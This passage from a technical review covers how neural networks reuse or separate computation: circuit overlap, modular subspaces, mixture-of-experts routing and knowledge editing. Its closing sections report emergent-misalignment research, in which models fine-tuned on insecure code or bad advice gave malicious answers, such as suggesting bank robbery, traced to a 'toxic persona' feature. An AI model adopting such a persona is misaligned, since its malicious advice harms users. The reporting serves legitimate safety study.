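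Averaging stored states can also lose details specific to an unusual algorithm. One of the invented algorithms, "kanex", adds 1 to every digit before summing. The researchers averaged Gemma-4-31B's states after it had read kanex in different programming languages. The model wrote an ordinary digit sum in all ten languages when given this average, but it usually kept the extra step when given the state from a single example.

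In a final test, the researchers changed each model's weights by fine-tuning it on nine Python examples of one invented algorithm, such as "vantril", which counts the different digits in a number. The more capable models could then write vantril in several languages in which they had never seen it. Pythia learned the Python version but did not transfer it to any other language. The capable models' result resembles Hinton and colleagues' onion example, in which learning about chimpanzees also changes what a network predicts about gorillas. But the models may have learned only that "vantril" is a new name for counting different digits, which they could already program in many languages. In that case, the languages share the meaning of the name, but the test does not show whether the models use the same machinery to write the code in each language.

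### A small model with a known structure

Christensen and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial data to find out what could lead a model to form such a state. Each sequence combined one of three "functions" with one of eight "languages". The function determined the pattern of symbols. In one pattern, the third symbol of each group was usually the sum of the first two, modulo 3. The symbols were written with tokens common to all languages 80% of the time, and otherwise with tokens specific to the sequence's language. Runs of blank tokens, which contained no information about the task, took the place of the formatting instruction.

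A model needs fewer dimensions if it represents the functions once instead of separately for each language. If the shared part needs 10 dimensions and each of 20 languages needs 5 more of its own, separate copies take 20 × (10 + 5) = 300 dimensions, and a shared representation takes 10 + 20 × 5 = 110. This saving is a separate reason for sharing from the neural race, which concerns the speed of learning.

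The researchers trained one version with attention limited to the current token and the seven before it, and another with dense attention, which could reach the whole sequence. Both came within 0.001 of the lowest possible prediction loss. The researchers then blocked attention to the informative part of each sequence and added a function and a language at the blanks. Composition succeeded in 99% of trials with the short window and 9% with dense attention.

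The dense model may still have had shared representations despite this large difference. When the researchers blocked its attention to the original sequence, it succeeded in only 8% of trials, even when that sequence specified the right function and language. It had stored almost nothing at the blanks because it could always use the earlier tokens directly, whereas the short-window model had to pass information from token to token. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a reusable state, but that a model with equally accurate predictions may not have one at a given place. As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't establish that large coding models form theirs for the same reason.

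### Counting shared attention heads

Other researchers have looked for reuse by identifying the circuit for each of two tasks and counting the parts they share. An early example, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and must complete the sentence with "Matthew". In the second, it reads a list of three coloured objects and must name the colour of one of them.

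In both circuits, some attention heads detect a repeated word, and others, called mover heads, copy a word from earlier in the text into the answer. Between these steps, inhibition heads in the name task direct the mover heads away from the repeated name, while content gatherer heads in the colour task direct them towards the object in the question. Of the 32 important heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) belong to both.

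GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. The inhibition heads were active in this task too, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of concentrating it on the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit behave more like the name circuit, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. Later heads responded as expected from the name circuit. This is stronger evidence of reuse than the 78% overlap, because the researchers could use one task's circuit to predict the effect of a change in another's. The result doesn't show that the model could have made the adjustment itself.

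*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares different ways of giving a model the same task. An instruction might ask for the capital city of Japan, while a prompt with examples might list "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The researchers converted each attention head's output into the words it most strongly promoted. Some heads promoted words that describe the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of these "lexical task heads" were the same for instructions and examples.

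The percentage depends on how the researchers defined the heads. A head qualified if at least one of its top ten words described the task in at least 10% of the prompts. Earlier researchers studied another kind of task representation, the function vector, and found that instructions and examples produced it mostly through different heads. Both findings can be true, since a model may recognize a task in several ways at once.

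### Overlap between unrelated tasks

A high percentage of shared parts means little if unrelated tasks share just as many. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this for six tasks, including addition, the name task and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They identified circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks and, separately, circuits made of single neurons inside the MLP blocks. A part belonged to a task's circuit if it ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the task's examples.

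For each task, the researchers compared the accuracy lost by ablating its own circuit with the average accuracy lost by ablating the other tasks' circuits. For circuits made of heads and blocks, the difference was 0.7 percentage points with one circuit-finding method and 5.4 with another. For circuits made of neurons, it was 29.4 and 26.8 points, respectively. The circuits of heads and blocks were therefore hardly specific to their tasks, while the neuron circuits mostly were, except in the name task, where ablating the neuron circuit did not affect accuracy.

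The neurons that recurred across a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and blocks, so a neuron circuit describes little of what happens in any single example, though it does separate one task from another. Li and Subramani also tried circuits made of features in one of the models, and these had much the same strengths and weaknesses as neuron circuits.

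The size of the parts explains some of the overlap. Only 26 of Gemma 2 2B's 234 heads and blocks are MLP blocks, so two circuits that each contained 23 MLP blocks would share at least 20 of them, whatever the tasks. Under the first method, the circuits in this model consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. But each block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block without using the same neurons. Counting this as reuse is like saying that two programs share code because their functions are stored in the same large file.

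The parts in a circuit depended more on the method used to find it than on the task. The first method's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23.

Li and Subramani argue that the 78% overlap in GPT-2 Medium could reflect either a shared algorithm or parts that every task needs. This objection applies more to the percentage than to the whole study. Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, and they pointed out that the known circuit for the "greater than" task shares essentially no heads with the name circuit in GPT-2 Small. In the "greater than" task, the model must complete a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number larger than 32. The repair experiment by Merullo and colleagues also showed that the shared heads play similar roles.

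Sharing general-purpose parts across tasks is still a form of reuse. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head attended mainly to the token at the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task. Similarly, most programs use the same routines for reading input and managing memory, but that doesn't mean they compute the same thing.

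### Shared algorithm or general machinery

Some experiments can separate the two explanations, because they predict different results.

| Experiment | If the tasks share an algorithm | If they share only general machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the overlap with that of unrelated tasks | Clearly greater for the related tasks | About the same |
| Ablate the shared parts | The related tasks suffer most | Nearly all tasks suffer |
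| Move activations from one task to the other | The expected change in the answer | No effect, or general disruption |
| Teach or correct one task | The other improves in the same way | The other improves little or not at all |

To test whether a model reuses the same parts for two tasks, researchers should select the parts using one task and keep that selection when they test the other. Otherwise they may find different parts for each task and mistake this for reuse. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) did this in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C and identified eight attention heads through which the number of each letter influenced the model's preference between "yes" and "no". They then gave the model sixteen written reports, such as statements that an item was open or not closed, and asked whether more reports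 supported one state than the other. Ablating the eight heads reduced accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while ablating random heads from the same layers reduced it by 0.8.

The heads therefore affect both tasks, but they may not weigh evidence in either. Both tasks end in "yes" or "no", and the heads could instead help to produce those answers. Testing a third task with yes-or-no answers but no evidence to weigh would help to tell these possibilities apart. If ablating the heads harmed that task just as much, they would probably be helping to produce yes-or-no answers in general.

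Yang and colleagues took the activations of the lexical task heads from prompts about capital cities and inserted them into prompts that contained only "Japan:". Activations from instructions and from examples improved the answers by similar amounts. As a control, they inserted activations from questions about currencies, which did not have the same effect. The two prompting styles thus share a task-specific signal. The signal also varies in strength. It was weaker in prompts that the model answered incorrectly, and strengthening it corrected some of the errors.

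The same study shows why counting heads can mislead. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced words for "cities" when the task was to name a capital, and words for "companies" when it was to name a product's manufacturer. This could still be reuse if the head describes whatever kind of answer the task requires, just as a program's function returns different results for different inputs. But the head might instead combine unrelated mechanisms in superposition. Researchers could test this by changing how the head handles capitals and checking whether its handling of manufacturers changes in the same way.

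A shared representation of a task doesn't necessarily mean shared machinery for carrying it out. In the coding experiments, a model might store "digit product" in one form for all languages, then use a separate mechanism to write the code in each. In a program, this would be a variable that every part can read, followed by a branch for each language. The transport and composition tests would still succeed, because they change only the variable. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some later steps depend on the language, since the model has separate features for answering in English, French and Chinese.

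The fine-tuning test gives more direct evidence about the models' internal mechanisms because it changes the weights, but it taught the models algorithms that they could already describe in familiar terms. A better test would start with an error that a model makes in several programming languages, such as stopping a loop one step too early. Researchers could correct the error using only Python examples, then check the other languages. If the error disappeared in those too, while unrelated errors remained, the model would probably be using one mechanism for all the languages, much as a programmer would call one function.

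## Testing for modules by removing parts

Researchers can test whether a trained network has modules by removing part of it and measuring which tasks it then performs worse. Choosing what to remove is the hard step, because two functions may be separable even when every neuron takes part in both.

### Selective responses and double dissociations

Researchers have often looked instead for selectivity, meaning neurons that respond more in one task than in another. Selectivity is easier to measure than the effects of damage, but a network can represent something without relying on it. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) gave ten recurrent networks a noisy motion signal and a noisy colour signal, and trained them to report the direction of whichever one a cue indicated. For each signal, they found the single direction in activation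 space that tracked it best. These directions accounted for about 77% of the variation in motion and 76% in colour, but removing either one changed the networks' accuracy by less than 0.5%.

Removing parts can also give misleading results. Suppose removing some neurons ruins task A and leaves task B intact. Those neurons may be specialized for A, or A may be harder and fail after any damage. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which removing one part harms only A and removing another harms only B. A difference in difficulty can't explain both results.

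Saha and colleagues found two subspaces in the motion and colour networks that come close to this standard. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Removed | Motion task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |

They measure the strength of a double dissociation with an index:

DDI = max(0, smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop)

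The intended drops are 0.364 for motion and 0.314 for colour, and the unintended drops are 0.036 and 0.026. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. A perfect score is 1, but these networks could not reach it because guessing gives 50% accuracy on a two-way choice, so accuracy could fall by only about 0.37.

### Networks trained on many cognitive tasks

Much of this work goes back to a 2019 experiment in which neuroscientists trained recurrent networks, each on all 20 of a set of tasks like those they give to monkeys. The tasks included pointing towards or away from a stimulus, remembering a direction, and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. The researchers measured how much each neuron's activity varied within each task and found that the neurons formed clusters, each active in a subset of tasks.

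In two of the tasks, the network received two kinds of stimulus at once and had to ignore one. Three groups of neurons handled these tasks. Removing the first group ruined only the task that used the first kind of stimulus, and removing the second ruined only the other task. Removing the third group harmed every task that involved choosing between stimuli. The network had learned two separate input stages and one shared decision stage, much like the better of the two antonym programs.

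Whether clusters appeared depended mostly on the neurons' activation function. Clusters were common in networks with ReLUs or softplus (a smooth version of the ReLU whose output is always positive) but rare in networks with tanh (an S-shaped function whose output lies between −1 and 1).

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) investigated what the clusters do, using similar networks trained on 15 tasks. A recurrent network repeatedly updates its activations, and some patterns of activation, called fixed points, stay the same as long as the input does. A ring of fixed points can store a direction, because the network settles at one place on the ring and stays there. Driscoll and colleagues call such a structure, together with the activity around it, a dynamical motif.

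Networks reused these motifs across tasks. In one task the network had to remember a stimulus and later point towards it, and in another it had to point away. The two tasks produced different activations while the stimulus was present, but afterwards both used the same ring to store the response direction. A programmer might write this as a condition that reverses the direction, followed by one memory function for both tasks.

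Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two tasks shared a motif by blending the inputs that specify each task, moving from one to the other in 20 steps. The relevant fixed point moved smoothly between two tasks about categories, so the tasks seemed to use one motif in slightly different positions. In the same network, the fixed point jumped between a delayed response away from the stimulus and an immediate response towards it. The researchers caution that a different route between the inputs might have revealed a shared fixed point for this second pair.

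Networks that were nearly ten times larger and trained without noise still shared motifs, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the sharing. Removing a cluster of neurons harmed performance on the tasks that needed its motif. For example, removing the neurons for delayed responses disrupted the fixed points during the response but not while the stimulus was present.

The tanh networks had similar clusters, but these did not line up with single neurons. Driscoll and colleagues explain this by proposing that when motifs might interfere with each other, networks keep them in subspaces at right angles. Two activity patterns are at right angles if multiplying them neuron by neuron and adding the products gives zero. When no activation is negative, this can happen only if no neuron is active in both patterns, so each motif needs its own neurons. When activations can be negative, the patterns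 (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles even though both neurons are active in each.

In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, networks trained on five kinds of economic choice also had both shared and separate representations. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces. The fifth, which required memory because it presented its options one after another, used a subspace nearly at right angles to the others.

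### Three ways to divide a layer

If modules can lie at an angle to the neurons, removing neurons will miss them. Saha and colleagues therefore look for a matrix Q that rewrites a network's activations h as

z = Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_res)

where z_A is meant for task A, z_B for task B, and z_res holds everything else. To remove A, they set z_A to zero and convert the result back into ordinary activations with the inverse of Q. They do this at every time step while the network runs.

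They define three levels of modularity by how freely Q may mix the neurons. In the examples below, a and b are the signals for the two tasks, and n₁ and n₂ are two neurons.

| Level | What Q may do | Example | How to recover the signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Sort the neurons into groups | n₁ = a, n₂ = b | Read each neuron |
| Orthogonal | Rotate the activation space | n₁ = a + b, n₂ = a − b | a = (n₁ + n₂)/2, b = (n₁ − n₂)/2 |
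| Linear | Rotate, stretch and skew it | n₁ = a + b, n₂ = b | a = n₁ − n₂, b = n₂ |

In the second example, if a = 3 and b = 1, the neurons have values 4 and 2. Setting the first neuron to zero leaves (0, 2), which gives the wrong values for both signals, a = 1 and b = −1. Removing a along its own direction leaves (1, −1), which gives a = 0 and b = 1. In the third example, a rotation cannot separate the signals because the combinations that recover a and b are not at right angles. The researchers limit how unevenly a linear map may stretch the space, since extreme stretching can exaggerate tiny differences.

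To find Q, they train it together with two simple readouts, f_A and f_B, which must give the right answers (y_A and y_B) from one subspace each:

L = L_A(f_A(z_A), y_A) + L_B(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λR

The term R, weighted by λ, keeps Q within the permitted level. The loss is lower when each subspace contains enough information for its own task. Damaging one task and not the other doesn't lower the loss, and the researchers measure this selective damage afterwards on new trials.

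They applied the method to networks trained on 11 of the 2019 tasks and compared two that have little in common, pointing away from a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. In the softplus networks, 74% of the neurons were clearly specialized for one of these tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh networks.

| Parts removed | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, grouped by selectivity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
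| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

When the researchers trained Q to sort the neurons in the tanh networks, instead of ranking them by selectivity, the index was still only 0.08. So these networks had separable functions that no selection of neurons could isolate. In the motion and colour networks, which also used tanh, the index stayed near zero for both neurons and rotations, and only linear maps produced a dissociation.

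In the softplus networks, linear subspaces scored slightly lower than rotated ones, although every rotation is also a linear map. The search evidently does not always find the best division, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

### Content and style, grammar and meaning

Saha and colleagues also looked for separable subspaces in existing vision and language models. These models have no pair of tasks to train the readouts on, so the researchers used pairs of examples that share one property and differ in another. For vision, some pairs showed the same scene in two artistic styles, and others showed two scenes in the same style. For language, they paired each sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that had the same grammatical structure but different words. Training Q brought matching examples together in the subspace for the property they shared.

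They tested the result on 10,000 new images, made from 100 scenes in 100 styles. For each image, they found the 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. When Q was a linear map in Swin Base, a vision transformer, neighbours in the style subspace shared the image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace. The ratio was 7 for rotations and 1.1 for groups of neurons. The corresponding ratios for content were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.0. Most other vision models behaved similarly, but in the ResNet family, an older design, the method mostly failed to isolate style.

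The language models showed the same contrast between neurons and subspaces. In GPT-2 XL, groups of neurons chosen for grammar were no better than those chosen for meaning at finding the sentence with matching grammar. With a linear map, the meaning subspace found the match about 5% as often as the grammar subspace.

The paper's abstract describes these results as dissociations under ablation, but the experiments measured retrieval. Nobody removed the style subspace and checked whether the model could still recognize objects, or removed the grammar subspace and checked what the model wrote. Like a successful probe, the results therefore show that a linear map can sort the information, but not that the models process it separately. Saha and colleagues say behavioural tests are the natural next step.

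### Does the map find modules or create them?

A flexible enough search might find an apparent division in any network. The map does not alter the computation, because applying Q and then its inverse returns the original activations. The effect of a removal therefore depends on how the rest of the network uses the missing directions. But the search picks one division out of very many. The researchers also estimated, every 100 rounds, how selectively removal would damage the two tasks, and at the end they kept the version with the best estimate.

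Several controls suggest that this selection cannot explain the results. In the motion and colour networks, learned linear maps had an average index of 0.26, while random maps with the same amount of stretching averaged 0.0009 and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.01. In Swin Base, maps trained on shuffled content and style labels separated neither. The method also failed to separate an image's exact content from the digit it showed, as it should, because the content determines the digit.

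Tasks with a common computation did not dissociate either. In one pair of tasks, networks chose the stronger of two stimuli, with or without a delay between them. Even under the most favourable settings, the index was 0.05 in softplus networks and zero in tanh networks. This is reassuring about the method, but the index could miss a perfectly separate memory for the delay. Removing that memory would harm only the delayed task, yet the index would still be near zero because removing the comparison would harm both tasks.

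When the researchers removed the remaining dimensions, z_res, from the motion and colour networks, accuracy fell from 87% to 72% on both tasks. Part of what the two tasks need therefore lies outside the two subspaces, either shared between the tasks or stored redundantly.

These subspaces divide a network's activations, but its weights may not divide the same way. If every neuron carries both signals, every weight between two neurons acts on both. In programming terms, the method can show that a network keeps two variables separate, but one function might still process both.

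### Learning the same function twice

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules among a network's weights. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask that multiplies each weight by 0 or 1. They trained the mask to preserve performance on one subtask, with a penalty for each weight it keeps. The remaining weights are the module for that subtask. Inverting the mask removes those weights and keeps the others.

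In their clearest test, networks added two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, modulo 100. The two sums had separate input and output neurons but were otherwise the same problem, so one adding mechanism could have handled both. The researchers gave the feedforward network (an MLP) one pair at a time, so that sharing a mechanism would not cause interference. The table shows accuracy after they deleted the module for each sum.

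| Module deleted | MLP: a + b | MLP: c + d | Recurrent: a + b | Recurrent: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| c + d | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

This is a strong double dissociation, and it means each network had learned addition twice instead of reusing one mechanism. A double dissociation shows that two mechanisms are independent, but they may still do the same job, like two copies of a function pasted into different parts of a program.

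The result reversed when a network had to either add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The operations shared many weights near the input and output and fewer in between. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depended more on where the data entered and left than on whether the computations were alike.

They suggest that routing is the obstacle. To reuse one adder, a network must convert both pairs of numbers to the same form, send them to the same place and deliver each result to the right output. An ordinary network has to learn this routing along with the computation. The neural race experiments avoided the problem because the researchers supplied the gates. In Driscoll and colleagues' networks, all tasks used the same inputs and outputs, which may be one reason the tasks shared so much.

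In another experiment, a network learned to recognize handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled, with a different shuffle for each new task. The network could have learned a new first layer to undo each shuffle and kept the later layers unchanged, but it used fresh weights until it ran short of them. It shared far more weights across tasks in the later layers when the researchers initialized each mask to favor weights already in use, so the network could reuse weights but did not do so by default.

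The evidence on language-like tasks is harder to interpret. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP", and then trained masks on commands in which "jump" never appeared in combination with other words. The masked networks did badly on the combinations, although the full networks had handled them. They inferred that particular combinations had their own weights. But the penalty used in training a mask favours the smallest set of weights that fits the examples, so the training might delete a general rule if a narrower one is enough. The addition result is more secure, because the weights left after each deletion could still compute the other sum.

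All these networks were small, and the later experiments on programming languages and antonyms found much more reuse in large language models. A transformer can also route data more easily, because its attention heads can bring different data to the same weights. That doesn't guarantee reuse, since the small transformer that Csordás and colleagues tested on the command task had the same weakness as the recurrent network.

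### Mixture-of-experts models

Some networks have routing built in. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers each contain several MLPs, called experts, instead of one. A small component called the router scores the experts for every token and runs only the few with the highest scores. The idea goes back to 1991. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes the design as the dominant choice for scaling up language models.

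Suppose a layer has four experts, the router picks the top two, and a token's scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. In a common version, the router turns the two highest scores into proportions, e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73 and e¹ / (e² + e¹) = 0.27, and the layer outputs

y = 0.73 · E₁(x) + 0.27 · E₂(x)

Experts 3 and 4 do not run at all. Nothing changes if the third score rises from 0.5 to 0.99, but if it rises to 1.01, expert 3 replaces expert 2 and the output jumps.

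This is the closest thing to an `if` statement in widely used language models, since the experts that are not chosen are not run. But the layer still takes a weighted sum of the two chosen experts' outputs, and each such layer selects experts separately for each token. All tokens still pass through the same attention heads, and every expert reads from the same residual stream and adds its output to it. Some designs also include shared experts that process every token.

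A programmer would give each branch a clear purpose, and early studies of multilingual models reported experts that mainly served particular languages. The survey *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) also cites an analysis of the open model OLMoE that found strong specialization. Other results suggest less specialization. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that serves every domain. It also cites 2025 reports by Lo and colleagues that single experts often have several unrelated roles, and by Olson and colleagues that routing only weakly follows the subject categories people use.

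Some of this disagreement may come from looking for the wrong categories. Herbst and colleagues used an automated method to describe hundreds of experts and concluded that the experts specialize in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than in subjects such as biology. They also found that neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in ordinary MLPs, especially when the router selects a smaller share of the experts.

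An expert may serve several purposes even if it performs narrow operations. *RouterInterp* (2026) points out that text contains far more specific topics, constructions and patterns of reasoning than a layer has experts. If a layer with 64 experts sends each of 10,000 such patterns to one expert, some expert must receive at least 157. The paper proposes that an expert typically specializes in a collection of unrelated patterns, which it calls superposed specialization, although the arithmetic alone doesn't rule out that they are related. The proposal is compatible with Herbst and colleagues' findings if their descriptions capture each expert's main role and miss the others.

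Most of this evidence shows when experts are active. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) notes that such usage patterns reveal little about what each expert has learned. The same problem arises with selective neurons, on a smaller scale.

Removing an expert would be a better test, but if expert 2 is missing in the example above, the router runs expert 3 in its place. Performance might then stay the same because expert 2 did nothing important, or because expert 3 had learned the same thing. To tell these apart, researchers could remove both experts together, then check that removing a different pair harms different tasks.

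## Changing one behaviour and watching the others

Adding a Spanish branch to the antonym program leaves the English and French answers unchanged, unless the new code overwrites a variable that the old code reads. Training a network on a new task changes weights that other tasks also use. How much the network's answers on each of those tasks change depends on how much the task overlaps with the new one.

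### One training step, two inputs

Take a tiny network with two weights, w, whose output for an input x is the dot product w · x (multiply the numbers in pairs and add). One step of gradient descent on input a changes the weights by

Δw = η · r · a

where r is the error on a (the target minus the output) and η sets the size of the step. The output for another input b then changes by

Δw · b = η · r · (a · b)

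Suppose the weights start at (0, 0), η is 0.5, and a = (1, 0) has a target of 1. After one step on a, the weights are (0.5, 0), and the output for a has risen from 0 to 0.5. The output for b = (0.6, 0.8) has also risen, from 0 to 0.3. If the target for b is also 1, its error has fallen from 1 to 0.7 without any training on b, which is transfer. If the target for b is −1, its error has grown from 1 to 1.3, which is interference. Both effects come from the overlap a · b, which is 0.6 here. The output for an input with no overlap with a, such as (0, 1), doesn't change.

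Interference can occur even when one set of weights could produce both correct answers. The weights (1, −2) give 1 for a and −1 for b. If the target for a then changes to 0 and training uses only a, the weights move to (0, −2) and the output for b changes to −1.6. The weights (0, −1.25) would have given the correct output for both inputs, and training would have moved towards them if it had included examples of b.

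In a larger network, the gradients of the two outputs replace a and b, and the formula holds approximately for small steps. Separate branches make the overlap zero because the weights used for one input do not affect the output for the other. Shared weights can also give an overlap of zero if their positive and negative contributions cancel, so an unchanged output does not prove that the two inputs use separate weights.

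In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen described an extreme case in which a small network learned sums containing a 1, then lost them while learning sums containing a 2. This was an early example of catastrophic forgetting, which they called catastrophic interference. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues at Google gave engineers the general rule that in machine learning systems "changing anything changes everything". According to the formula, the changes also differ in size, so many may be too small to notice.

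### Rewriting one fact

Knowledge editing tries to change a single fact in a trained model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined a well-known editing method called ROME and causal tracing, the technique ROME's inventors used to decide where to edit. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence and then restores the original activations a few layers at a time. With noise on "The Space Needle", one model's probability for "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001. The layers whose restoration brings the answer back are the ones that carry the fact. On average these were early and middle MLP layers, so ROME edits layer 6 of 28 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

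ROME changes one weight matrix W by adding the product of two vectors:

W′ = W + u vᵀ

For an input k, the layer's output changes by u multiplied by v · k. ROME chooses v using statistics about many other subjects, so that v · k is large for the edited subject and small for the rest. This is the same interference formula, but now the editor chooses the overlap. Hase and colleagues judge an edit partly by whether neighbouring facts stay the same. After an edit that moves Paris to another country, for instance, the model should still place Marseille in France.

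If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing the fact should work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J got right, editing each at nine layers. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

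ROME's success rate was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information that other layers contributed. A programmer can do the same by assigning a new value to a variable just before the program prints it. The output changes, but the programmer doesn't learn which line set the original value. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a network stores a fact.

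### When the consequences do not follow

In a well-organized program, changing a stored value changes every result that depends on it. Suppose an edit makes a language model treat Fernando Santos, a Portuguese citizen, as a citizen of Argentina. The model should then name Argentina's president when asked for the head of state of Santos's country. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, tested editing methods on 3,000 sets of questions that, like this one, require chaining two to four facts. The table gives accuracy for GPT-2 XL.

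| Method | The edited fact alone | Chained questions |
|---|---|---|
| ROME (2022) | 61.5% | 12.5% |
| MEMIT (2023) | 46.8% | 8.5% |
| AlphaEdit (2025) | 48.7% | 9.5% |
| CaKE (2025) | 76.7% | 40.5% |
| MCircKE (2026) | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| MCircKE with CaKE's training questions | 77.4% | 49.4% |

AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that leave a set of preserved knowledge unaffected. This limits interference but doesn't make the model use the new fact elsewhere. CaKE trains the model on chained questions written about the new fact.

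Zhao and colleagues propose MCircKE, a method that edits a circuit. MCircKE compares a chained question with a version about a different person and estimates how much each connection in the model contributes to the difference between the answers. It keeps the few thousand connections with the largest effects and trains small corrections only to the weight matrices those connections involve. In a test of 1,000 cases on GPT-2 Large, MCircKE scored 67.7% on chained questions, compared with 39.3% for updating the whole model, 26.0% for updating only the MLPs, and 15.1% for updating an equal number of random connections.

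Locating the computation seems to help here, although it didn't in Hase and colleagues' experiments. The aims differed, since an edit in almost any layer can change one answer, but to answer a chained question the model must pass the new fact on to later steps. Zhao and colleagues found that the model answered a chained question using components in the middle and late layers that were inactive when it recalled one of the facts alone. Part of the advantage may come from the method's search, though, because it uses a chained question built from the related facts, which ROME never receives. The lead over CaKE was also smaller in GPT-J, at 59.3% against 56.3%.

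All these scores are for one edit at a time. The circuits for 200 different facts overlapped far more than random sets of the same size, so a long series of edits would repeatedly change the same components. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the edits would interfere with each other.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

Editing often changes too little, whereas training on a narrow task can change too much. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate they found as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions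 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so it depended more on the apparent intention behind the code than on the code itself.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared in a reasoning model trained only with scores for its answers, not with examples of bad ones.

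To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose after the bad training, and tested the top 1,000 by adding each feature's direction to the activations. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

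Their explanation is that the model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice makes the flawed code more likely, which reduces the training error, but the same character also influences answers about money or politics. In neural race terms, thousands of different examples strengthen one shared feature, while only a few strengthen the features specific to each security flaw.

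This is good causal evidence that coding and general conversation share features. But different training sets produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, so misalignment doesn't come down to a single feature. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors. Other features, such as one for sarcasm, were more effective at producing factual errors.

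### Was the shared feature there beforehand?

Nadaf looked for the shared structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, before any bad training. Nadaf gave the model identical responses twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in the model's activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four topics. On a scale from 0 to 1, these subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces.

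Removing the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared subspace to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. But removing it also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so the intervention didn't separate that behaviour from the misaligned answers.

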